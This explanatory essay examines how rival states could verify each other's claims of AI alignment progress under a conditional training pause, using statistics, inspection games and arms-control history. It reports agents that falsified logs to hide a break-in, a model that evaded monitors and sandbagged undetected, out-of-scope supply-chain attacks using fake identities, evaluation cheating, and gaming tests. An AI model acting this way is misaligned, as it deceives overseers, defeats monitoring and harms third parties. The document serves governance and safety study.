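# How rival states could verify each other's claims of progress on AI alignment

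## What a claim of alignment progress is and why a rival state doubts it

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and overseers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Some researchers have proposed that states halt or slow the training of the most powerful AI systems until alignment has improved enough to continue safely. Under this conditional pause, training resumes when someone reaches an alignment milestone, a safety result that the parties wrote down in advance. Whoever reaches it may well be a rival government, which has its own reasons to want training to resume and will not hand over its best AI system for inspection.

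Suppose two rival states, A and B, each home to companies that build advanced AI, have both stopped frontier training. Their agreement lets a state resume once it has a model that meets an agreed alignment milestone and the other state has accepted the evidence. Some months in, B announces that its newest model, which it finished before the pause and has since reworked with new safety methods, meets the milestone. B publishes a summary of its test results but does not release the model or explain its training. A, the verifying state, must now accept or refuse the claim made by B, the claiming state. If A accepts and B is wrong, B will resume building stronger systems with safety methods that do not work, which endangers other countries as well as B. Refusing a correct claim would deny B the benefits of continuing and give it a grievance, and perhaps a reason to leave the agreement.

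In late 2026 this case is hypothetical, because the United States and China have no agreement to pause and no arrangement for verifying each other's claims. They do have a dialogue on advanced AI, meant for sharing testing methods and sending alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development.

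A pause that ends on a scientific result would also be new in treaty-making. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and finds none that was set to end when a stated result was achieved. START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years, and the two governments could hardly dispute when that time had passed. They could also agree to extend the treaty, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

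### What B is claiming

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer or a command to a computer. The numbers that determine what a model does are called its weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights are set by training, not by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data, compares its output with the wanted output, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many times. The final weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or change it with further training.

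The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can match or exceed today's most advanced ones on many tasks. Training one takes a huge amount of computing power, which the Board says has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Developers choose the training process and not the individual weights, so they do not know in advance everything the finished model will do. They find out by evaluation, which means putting the model through tasks or situations, recording what it does and scoring the results.

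Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do, such as write working malware or plan a chemical synthesis. Others measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has several options. An incident from 2026 involved both. It concerned agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. Breaking in and falsifying the logs both took capability, but the fact that the agents falsified the logs at all is evidence of their propensity, which is the part that bears on alignment.

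B's claim is mostly about propensity. Its model is presumably capable of a lot of harm, or there would be little reason for a pause, and B says the model will not do that harm against its overseers' wishes. This is harder to establish than a capability, which a single success can prove. To show that a model lacks a bad propensity, the tester has to examine how often the behaviour occurs, in which situations, and whether the test situations resemble the ones the model will meet later. A model can also pass because it is too weak to misbehave. If it cannot tamper with its own monitoring, it will pass every test of whether it tampers, but the stronger successor that B trains after the pause may fail.

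### What it would mean for A to verify the claim

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. B's claim does not quite fit this definition, because B wants to show that it has reached a goal and not only that it has kept a rule. The process is much the same, though, since in both cases one side produces evidence and the other decides whether it is good enough.

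Trusting B would take less effort than verifying its claim. A could accept the announcement because B has been honest before, or because A sees no reason for B to lie, but A's security would then depend on its judgment of B's motives. B's published summary is a form of self-reporting, which is better than trust alone because it gives A something specific to check. The European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which AI developers report on their own systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes these and adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

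This kind of verification differs from spying, which A can do without asking B, by studying satellite pictures and recruiting informants. Harack and colleagues count such unilateral methods as a useful part of verification for learning the broad outline, such as how much a rival is investing in chips and power supply. They expect these methods to reveal much less about what the chips are computing, because that information does not reliably reach other states. To check a claim about a model's behaviour, A therefore needs cooperative verification, in which B actively helps prove its claim and A weighs the result together with what it knows from other sources.

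Whether A can do without verification depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because, as Harack and colleagues recount, the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. On chemical weapons, states delayed agreement for decades until they had solved the problem of verification. With frontier AI, an undetected violation could do serious harm. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With that gap, a false claim that goes undiscovered for a year could change who leads.

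Harack and colleagues compare the general situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Both states do better if both keep the agreement than if both break it, yet each is tempted to break it alone. The states can sustain cooperation if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating quickly enough to retaliate before the cheater benefits. Verification provides that detection. It also lets an honest B prove its honesty. If B couldn't do so, it would have little to gain from doing the safety work properly.

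### Why a missile count is easier

Nuclear arms control is the usual comparison, and it is encouraging up to a point. Toward the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of politically possible deals, and Harack and colleagues credit them with helping to bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But verification alone does not keep a treaty in force. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to the 1991 START treaty, while accusing the United States of non-compliance, and New START has now expired. Still, a missile is large and in only one place at a time, and inspectors from both countries can recognize one on sight.

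Alignment is not visible from outside, because a data centre running an aligned model has the same buildings, chips and power lines as one running a misaligned model. A can therefore see the pause much better than it can see the grounds for ending it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours verifying computing power because it is physical and measurable, and training a frontier model takes a great deal of it, so a forbidden training run ought to leave traces. (Even so, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, though they probably could after five years of serious effort.) Reaching an alignment milestone leaves no comparable trace. Finke warns that the methods for checking the restrictions might not overlap much with those for checking whether to relax them.

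There is no agreed instrument for measuring alignment either. The natural candidate would be interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because examining the weights might reveal the model's goals. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to another party. Finke examines a possible milestone that would require a complete list of intelligible "features" (roughly, the concepts that make up the model's computation) to explain the model's outputs, and reports that researchers have no agreed and precise version that could go into a treaty. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for independent global research on verification, which suggests that the problem is not yet considered solved.

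States could instead choose a milestone that is easier to check, but such milestones tend to be the weakest evidence of whether training is safe. Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement on how well each tracks the real risk and how easily everybody can tell that the parties have met it. A fixed time limit scores low on tracking risk and high on ease of checking. Progress in preparedness, which includes alignment research, scores high on tracking risk and medium on ease of checking. These grades are one author's qualitative judgments, and "medium" seems generous for alignment alone, since Finke also calls it an open problem how best to determine such progress.

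A model is also easier to swap or alter after an inspection than a missile is. Its weights are a file that B can copy in minutes, so B can show A one copy and run another. B can also change the model's behaviour with a short bout of extra training, or just by rewriting the standing instructions it receives. The altered version can be the same size and run on the same chips, so an inspector walking through the data centre would not notice the difference.

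### The three obstacles

Even if A and B agree on what the milestone means and B shares its evidence, A still has three reasons to doubt B's claim.

B may be lying about its progress. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) places AI near nuclear weapons among the things that are hard to check, because the relevant information can be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. If B knows A's test questions in advance, it can train its model to pass those questions and little else, which Harack calls teaching to the test. The pressure to pass may come from companies as much as from the government. Finke expects firms with a financial stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into satisfying the condition, whether or not that serves its purpose.

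B may also be honestly mistaken, and this is where the comparison with arms control is weakest. A government can count its own missiles, but it may not know whether its own model is aligned, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges many properties of frontier models difficult to verify even for the people who built them. A spy who read every memo in B's laboratories might therefore learn only that B believes its claim, and not whether the claim is true.

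An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose B's model acts against its overseers in one situation out of 10,000, and B tests it in 1,000 situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that B sees no failures is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%, so B will probably report a clean result in good faith. If the model then meets a million such situations in wide use, it will fail about 100 times. Even this is a favorable case, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them.

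Something similar has happened with a related property, resistance to misuse. Finke describes a trial in which testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to draw harmful output from a protected system. They often succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none managed all ten. The developers then opened the system to a public challenge, and within five days several people had strategies that worked on all ten. The first result was true, but the trial had exposed the system to far less than it would face in public use.

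The remaining obstacle is that proof may expose secrets. B could answer many of A's questions by handing over the weights, but A could then run the model and search it for weaknesses to use against B. Researchers call this the transparency-security trade-off. It also applies to less sensitive information than the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even the location or capacity of computing equipment could reveal other strategic information. Commercial developers already limit what friendly evaluators can see. According to Harack, outsiders generally get "black box" access, which lets them put questions to a model and read its answers but not inspect its weights, training data or algorithms. A also has secrets to protect. A test of how much a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge, so A will not want to send the test to B.

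## Turning a claim about alignment into statements another state can check

State A cannot check State B's claim that its model is aligned, because the claim covers every situation the model might meet. B does not say which situations it tested, how often the model failed in them, or how many failures it considers acceptable. The two states need narrower claims before they can argue about evidence.

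Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory if a method of checking that exposed no secrets at all could verify it. They treat verifiability in practice as a separate and messier question. The same test helps identify individual claims that another state can check. If B willingly gave A the weights, the training data and its engineers' notebooks, A could probably establish whether B ran a certain test in March. A could not establish whether the model is aligned, because nobody has a reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights. Better protection for B's secrets would not make that claim checkable, so the states have to replace it.

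### Four statements in place of one

B could offer four kinds of statement instead. The model names and numbers in these examples are invented.

"Model B-7 attacks computers outside its instructions in fewer than 0.1% of runs of test T" is a property claim, a claim about how a particular model behaves or what it contains. It specifies a model, a behaviour, a test and a limit, each of which A can challenge separately.

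"B ran test T on B-7 before putting it to work, and reported every result" is a process claim, meaning a claim about what the developer did. Process claims are often easier to check than claims about how a model behaves, but they can be true even if the model failed the test badly.

The claim "Training method M cuts the failure rate of an open model by nine-tenths" is about a method, so A can repeat the experiment on a reference model open to all parties, without access to B's own systems. This would not show whether M also works on B-7.

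"A monitoring system watches everything B-7 does with computer tools" describes a safeguard. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its model GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September 2026, states that monitoring for misaligned behaviour covers all external use in which the model operates tools. It also reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. B can therefore truthfully claim to have a safeguard even if it does not work well. To show that it works, B would need another failure rate, for the monitor.

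The table compares these statements with the one that A would most like to have.

| Statement | Evidence B could offer | Access A needs | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a named model | Scores and transcripts from an agreed test, with proof of which weights produced them | Black-box: outputs only | What the model can do; also A's questions, if B sees them |
| A test that B ran | Dated logs, test plans, staff interviews | Records and people | B's working methods, and weaknesses that B found |
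| A method that works on agreed models | A recipe that A can repeat | The reference model only | The method, which may also help A build stronger models |
| A safeguard in place | Design documents, logs, a drill with a planted violation | Grey-box: some of the internals and surrounding systems | The layout of B's defences |
| No hidden goal | No accepted proof; at best a thorough search that found nothing | White-box: all of the internals | Nearly everything, including the weights |

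Narrow wording informs A and also protects B. Harack and colleagues point out that the trade-off between transparency and security depends partly on how specific the disclosed information is, and that a check that demonstrated compliance and nothing else might involve no trade-off. The last row is the worst option in the table because B would expose the most and A would still not have an answer.

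### Three approaches to checking them

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three approaches to verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Its twelve authors, from the United States, China and Europe, regard the approaches as complementary and caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity. Proposals by other researchers show what each approach could mean for B's claim.

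Oversight relies on people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists audits by human inspectors, which need some access and trust, and legal protection for whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer. Inspectors could establish whether B ran its tests, reported the bad results and used competent staff. They can also judge whether test T was any good, which takes expertise and argument. But inspectors see more than they need to, and B can prepare the site before they arrive.

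The kind of proof that fits here relies on mathematics. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong in China, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data. For B's failure rate, such a proof could show that a particular weights file produced these answers to these questions, but not whether the questions were useful.

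Infrastructure means the chips, cables and buildings. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one design. Network taps would help establish what a data centre was running, and computers would then rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. Each state would supply machines it trusts for the reruns, and the two sets of results would be cross-checked. This could show that B ran the workloads it declared, but a declared workload can still produce a dangerous model.

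Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility. Simpler devices fitted to existing machines, such as tamper-detecting power meters, could be ready sooner, but they cannot show what the machines are computing.

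A would therefore want all three to check the failure rate of B-7. Cryptography could tie the score to a weights file, and monitoring the data centre could confirm that the test ran as B described. People would have to decide whether passing the test is evidence of alignment.

### Why "no hidden goal" carries a heavier burden

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof between statements that something exists or happened and statements that something is absent. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To prove it lacks a capability, the state may have to supply a large amount of evidence of several kinds.

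"The model has no hidden goal" is a negative claim, which makes it hard to verify. One transcript in which the model pursues a secret aim would refute it, but no single transcript can prove it. Proving it by checking every possible input is infeasible. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of, say, 100,000, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible inputs only 20 units long.

Harack and colleagues identify three ways inspectors have handled negative claims. Each is worth trying on the claim that an AI has no hidden goal.

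Inspectors usually start from a declaration in which a state lists its sites, objects and activities. They then check this finite list of concrete claims. B can declare its models and tests this way, but not a goal that it does not know its model has.

Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies in what a state has declared. The equivalent for an AI model is to let A's experts search it for a hidden goal. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, which A could measure by planting a goal in a reference model and seeing whether they find it. Finding the planted goal would make the failed search more convincing, though a goal that arose by accident in training might be harder to find than a planted one.

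The remaining technique is to account for a limited resource. If inspectors know how many chips B has and can account for 95% of the chips' working time, at most 5% is left for anything forbidden (these figures are also invented). I see no way to do this for a model's goals, because a model has no fixed stock of behaviour for testers to account for.

In its document on Astra, OpenAI says it has "not seen evidence" that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, a practice known as steganography. This careful wording describes OpenAI's search, not the model. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Both findings make the lack of evidence less reassuring. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*,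 a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the steganography claims unjustified. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

If even a developer with full access cannot show more than this, A should not expect a rival to prove the negative from outside. The practical substitute is a limit on how often a defined behaviour occurs.

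### What a clean test result supports

Suppose B tests its model n times and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. That gives

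(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and, after taking logarithms,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, B can claim a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. In the earlier example, where B's model failed once in 10,000 situations and B saw 1,000 clean trials, B could have claimed only "below 0.3%", which would have been true but is a limit 30 times the actual rate. To support "below 1 in 10,000", B would need 30,000 clean trials.

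Trials of agents can be slow and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently had two OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars, which any government could afford. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take three million runs and cost about $500 million.

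The formula also depends on the trials being independent. If B writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, it has 3,000 runs, but the model may behave much the same way in all 100 runs of a scenario. In the extreme case, B has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%, not 0.1%.

B could also repeat the test and publish only a run with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If B runs the whole test 20 times, the chance of at least one such run rises to about 64%. A therefore needs to know about every run, so B has to accompany the failure rate with a process claim about how it tested.

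Even with honest reporting, the bound covers only situations like those in the test. A learns almost nothing about what B-7 would do with control of a data centre from three thousand clean trials in which it answers customers' emails. Increasing n does not fix this, because the extra trials come from the same set of situations.

### A measured propensity and its conditions

On 28 September 2026 AISI published a measurement of the kind that B might offer. It tested how often AI models carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install or build on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. In simulation, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so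 in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how the model carried out the attacks. It picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code under. It built trust with harmless contributions and posted supporting comments from other fake identities until the simulated reviewer approved the code.

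A rival would need to know a good deal about the test to interpret the 29.2% figure properly, starting with which version of the system AISI used. Without those details, it could easily mistake the figure for the share of all tasks on which Astra attacks somebody. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate filters meant to block this activity, so the figure describes the model without its normal protection. That is useful for judging alignment, but it does not measure the risk from the product customers use.

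The task and the wording of the instructions matter too. Punto Informatico reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and a model with no obvious legitimate route may be more inclined to look for an illegitimate one. AISI also tried instructions that explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks. This result is separate from the 29.2% and arguably more worrying, because the stricter wording leaves less room for misunderstanding.

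An earlier episode suggests that instructions can affect such a result. In AISI tests in July 2026, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. OpenAI reports that the agents had live internet access but no explicit rules on how to use it, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

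A rival would also need to know what happened when the model asked for permission. Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. B could argue that such a run should not count as an unsanctioned attack, and A could disagree. They would have to settle this before the test, because afterwards each would know which answer suited it.

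Help Net Security's report doesn't give the number of runs, which affects the comparison between models. For example, rates of 29.2% and 6.3% could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or from 140 and 30 attacks in 480 runs each. GPT-5.5 made no attacks. Over 48 runs, that would support only a rate below about 6%, which hardly separates it from Sol, while over 480 runs it would support a rate below about 0.6%.

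AISI says the main limitation is simulation awareness, meaning that the model may have noticed its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently as a result. Faults in the test environment can also change what a result means. In the network test that supplied the cost figures above, a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

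Other tests of whether these models stay within their limits give very different numbers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat, defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal, in 12.6% of runs of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. That figure counts attempts, while the 6.3% counts completed attacks. OpenAI's own "honeypot" test measures whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when its task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%.

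Astra behaved far better than Sol on OpenAI's honeypot but far worse in AISI's simulation. The difference may depend partly on whether a model had met similar situations in training, and OpenAI later revised its document to clarify how the honeypot relates to Astra's training. If an alignment milestone had required a new model to stay within its scope more reliably than the last one, Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's.

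## What each state gains by overstating or understating its progress

When two reasonable tests give opposite results for the same model, as happened with Astra, B can choose which result to publish. Its choice will depend on what would happen if the model passed, which depends on how the agreement ends the pause.

### Two rules for ending the pause

The agreement could let each state resume as soon as it passes (the individual rule) or make every state wait until all have passed (the joint rule). How each rule affects a state depends on whether its models were more or less capable than its rivals' when the pause began.

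Under the individual rule, the first state to pass can train while its rival cannot. This could let a leading state extend its lead or a lagging state overtake, so both have a strong reason to overstate their progress. Understating gains them little, because a state that fails holds back only itself.

Under the joint rule, passing gives a state no head start, but any state can prolong the halt for everyone by failing. A longer halt helps a lagging state if the agreement restricts only frontier training. The state can spend the time building data centres, hiring researchers and studying its rival's published methods, so the gap will be narrower when training resumes.

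| Rule | State | Gain from overstating | Gain from understating | Gain from rejecting a rival's true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each resumes when it passes | Leading | Large: trains alone and extends its lead | Small: may hide capability | Large: keeps the rival from catching up |
| Each resumes when it passes | Lagging | Large: trains alone and may overtake | Small: may obtain help | Large: keeps the rival from pulling away |
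| All resume when all have passed | Leading | Moderate: ends a halt that erodes its lead | Small: may hide capability | Small: prolongs its own halt |
| All resume when all have passed | Lagging | Small: mostly prestige | Large: more time to catch up, perhaps with help | Moderate: prolongs the halt without failing a test itself |

The sizes in the table are rough judgments, but they suggest that the joint rule mainly shifts the incentive from announcing success early to stalling, which is harder to prove. A can check B's claim of a pass by repeating the test and looking for failures. To expose a false claim of failure, however, A has to show that B could have passed and chose not to, and a laboratory that is stuck looks much like one that is working slowly on purpose. Letting any state that has passed resume without the others after a deadline would limit the stalling but bring back some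 of the race to pass first.

### Claiming too little

Besides buying time, B may report poor safety results because good ones would reveal its capabilities. Suppose its best safety method uses a powerful model to monitor a weaker one. If B publishes how much the monitor catches, A learns something about how powerful the monitor is. If the agreement sets easier safety tests for weaker models, B might also make a model do badly on capability tests so that it seems better aligned than it is.

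A state that reports difficulties may also receive safety methods, computing time or experts from states that want the pause to end. Whether this tempts the state to understate its progress depends on the terms of the aid. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) describes a case with the opposite terms. In the early 1990s, the US Senate forbade financial help for destroying Russian strategic weapons unless the president could certify that Russia was committed to moving toward compliance with its arms-control agreements. Aid on those terms gives a government a reason to exaggerate its compliance.

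### Claiming too much

Under the individual rule, a state that overstates its progress gains mainly by resuming early. Prestige is a weaker motive, but it exists under both rules. The first state to announce an aligned frontier model could present itself as the responsible power and press others to adopt its methods as the international standard.

B's government may also repeat a false claim that it believes, because it depends for test results on developers who want to resume training. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes an extreme case, in which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to convince Stalin that his technique would double or triple crop yields. Stalin and then Khrushchev gave the technique full state support and suppressed sound genetics, so the official Soviet position on genetics was wrong without any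 leader having to lie to foreigners.

The developers may also sincerely believe a false claim, since a flawed model can pass an honest test. Threatening B with punishment does little to prevent this kind of error, because B believes its claim and doesn't expect to be caught in a lie. A heavy penalty might make B test longer before making a claim, but it might also make B reluctant to correct the claim later.

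### Rejecting a true claim

Even if B has met the milestone, A may prefer to reject the claim, especially under the individual rule, where accepting it means letting B train alone. A could hide this motive by asking for more trials, questioning whether the scenarios were independent, or arguing that the model noticed the test. These are all legitimate objections, so B would struggle to tell whether A was being cautious or obstructive.

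A state may also fear that its rival will not keep its word. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. It cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on.

The two states can make obstruction harder by setting the pass mark and the permitted objections before anyone has a result. A also has some reason for restraint if it expects to submit its own claim, because B could then raise the same objections.

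### When a false claim does not pay

Game theorists have studied contests between inspectors and the inspected since the early 1960s, when the US arms-control agency commissioned some of the first serious work. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

The basic calculation is short. Suppose B has not met the milestone and must decide whether to say that it has. Let G be what B gains from a false claim that nobody detects, L what it loses if A catches it, and d the probability that A does. If B tells the truth it stays paused, which counts as zero. The expected value of lying is then

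(1 − d) × G − d × L.

Lying does not pay when this is zero or less, meaning that d × L is at least (1 − d) × G. Rearranging gives

d ≥ G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the probability that a violation escapes detection.

With the invented values G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40, so a 25% chance of detection is enough. If the penalty L is only 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. A can therefore make up for mediocre tests with a heavy penalty, if B believes A will impose it.

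The formula assumes that B loses the whole gain when caught. But B might train for months before A finds out, and it would keep much of what it learned. If it keeps half the gain, the threshold becomes G / (G/2 + L), which is about 29% with the heavy penalty and 100% with the light one. With the light penalty, only certain detection would deter B. In a related model by Avenhaus, the violator's profit grows with the time before detection, so the timing of inspections matters as well as their accuracy.

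False alarms raise the threshold too. Suppose an honest B faces a false accusation with probability a, at a cost F. Honesty is then worth −aF instead of zero, and the condition becomes

d ≥ (G + aF) / (G + L).

With G = 10, L = 30, F = 20 and a 20% chance of a false accusation, A needs a 35% chance of catching a liar, up from 25%. A stricter test can therefore be self-defeating if it catches only a few more liars while wrongly flagging many honest states.

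If A is sure that B is honest, it will want to avoid inspecting, but once B knows this, lying becomes worthwhile for B again. Avenhaus illustrates the problem with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If they checked everybody, everybody would pay and they would collect no fines, but if there were only one inspector, many passengers would travel free. In the arms-control version, the inspector can induce compliance by announcing its strategy in advance and credibly committing to it, even when false alarms are possible. Fines in Munich covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly, Avenhaus suggests, because habitual fare dodgers recognized them. B will likewise try to lower d by learning what A looks for.

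The formula also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless, so they favour preventing violations. They propose a secure processor on AI chips that would block further training until a model had passed the required evaluations. That could stop B from resuming without permission, but somebody would still have to decide whether the evaluations were good enough.

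### Why B's announcement proves little

B gives up almost nothing by announcing success. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and the standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly convey only a rough range.

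For example, suppose that B's true progress is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A wants to let B use that fraction of its chips for training, while B always wants to use 0.1 more. If A believed exact reports, B would add 0.1 to each of them, and A would learn to discount them. B can credibly convey at most whether its progress is above or below 0.3. A then allows the midpoint of the reported range, which is either 0.65 or 0.15. When its progress is exactly 0.3, B wants 0.4, which is equally far from both allowances. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower allowance and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If B wanted an extra 0.25 or more, A could learn nothing from its reports.

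According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, talk can reveal everything when interests coincide and is worthless when they are directly opposed. Rival states are somewhere in between, since both want to avoid a disaster and each wants to be ahead, so some of B's statements are more believable than others. Under the individual rule, A can usually believe B's admission that its safety method has failed, because the admission keeps B paused, but under the joint rule the same admission might be a stalling tactic.

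*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If B could withhold evidence but not forge it, A would normally be suspicious of whatever B left out, though B might have an honest reason for withholding it, such as protecting its secrets.

B can also do something costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer if they don't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) finds that bluffing becomes possible when one act both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilization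 does.

There is some evidence that decision-makers respond to such signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both hand-tying and sunk-cost signals affected judgments of a leader's resolve. But a state can be fully resolved to keep its word and still be wrong about whether its model is aligned.

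For B's claim, a useful signal has to cost more if the claim is false. Building an expensive safety laboratory would not qualify, since B could build one whether or not its model was safe. These acts would be better:

- placing money or chips under a third party's control, to be forfeited if the model fails a later test
- letting A repeat the test at short notice, with new scenarios, after B has resumed training
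- giving its engineers legal protection if they contradict the official account

The forfeit adds to L in the formula. With G = 10 and L = 5, A needed a 67% chance of detection. If B also stands to forfeit something worth 25, L rises to 30 and the threshold falls to 25%. An honest B that trusts the test should mind the deposit much less than a lying B would, though it will still worry that A might rig the result.

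### The Soviet biological weapons declarations

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme that the treaty banned. The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect, so the chance of detection was low. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet government set up most of the institutes that violated the treaty after the United States had destroyed its own stockpile.

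At a review conference in 1986, the Soviet ambassador told the other members that his country had no biological weapons and did no work to develop them. In 1987 the Soviet government declared five laboratories under its Ministry of Defence. Those laboratories existed, but the declaration left out a second network under nominally civilian agencies. Incomplete declarations like this are harder to refute than denials, because inspectors can confirm every declared item and still miss the violation. B could do the same by reporting accurate results for one model and not mentioning another.

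Other governments had been suspicious for years. In 1979 an accident at a military plant released anthrax spores over the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on natural causes such as tainted meat, as the National Security Archive recounts. From 1984 the annual US compliance reports noted Soviet violations. Because suspicion alone did not stop the Soviet programme, d in the formula has to be the probability of finding proof that leads to a penalty.

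The crucial evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. When the American and British leaders confronted Gorbachev, he denied that the biological weapons programme existed. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents showing that the Soviet leadership was debating the cover-up while it rejected these protests. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a "lag in implementing" the treaty in January 1992, nearly 17 years after it came into force. That September, Russia admitted that the violations had continued until March, according to *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

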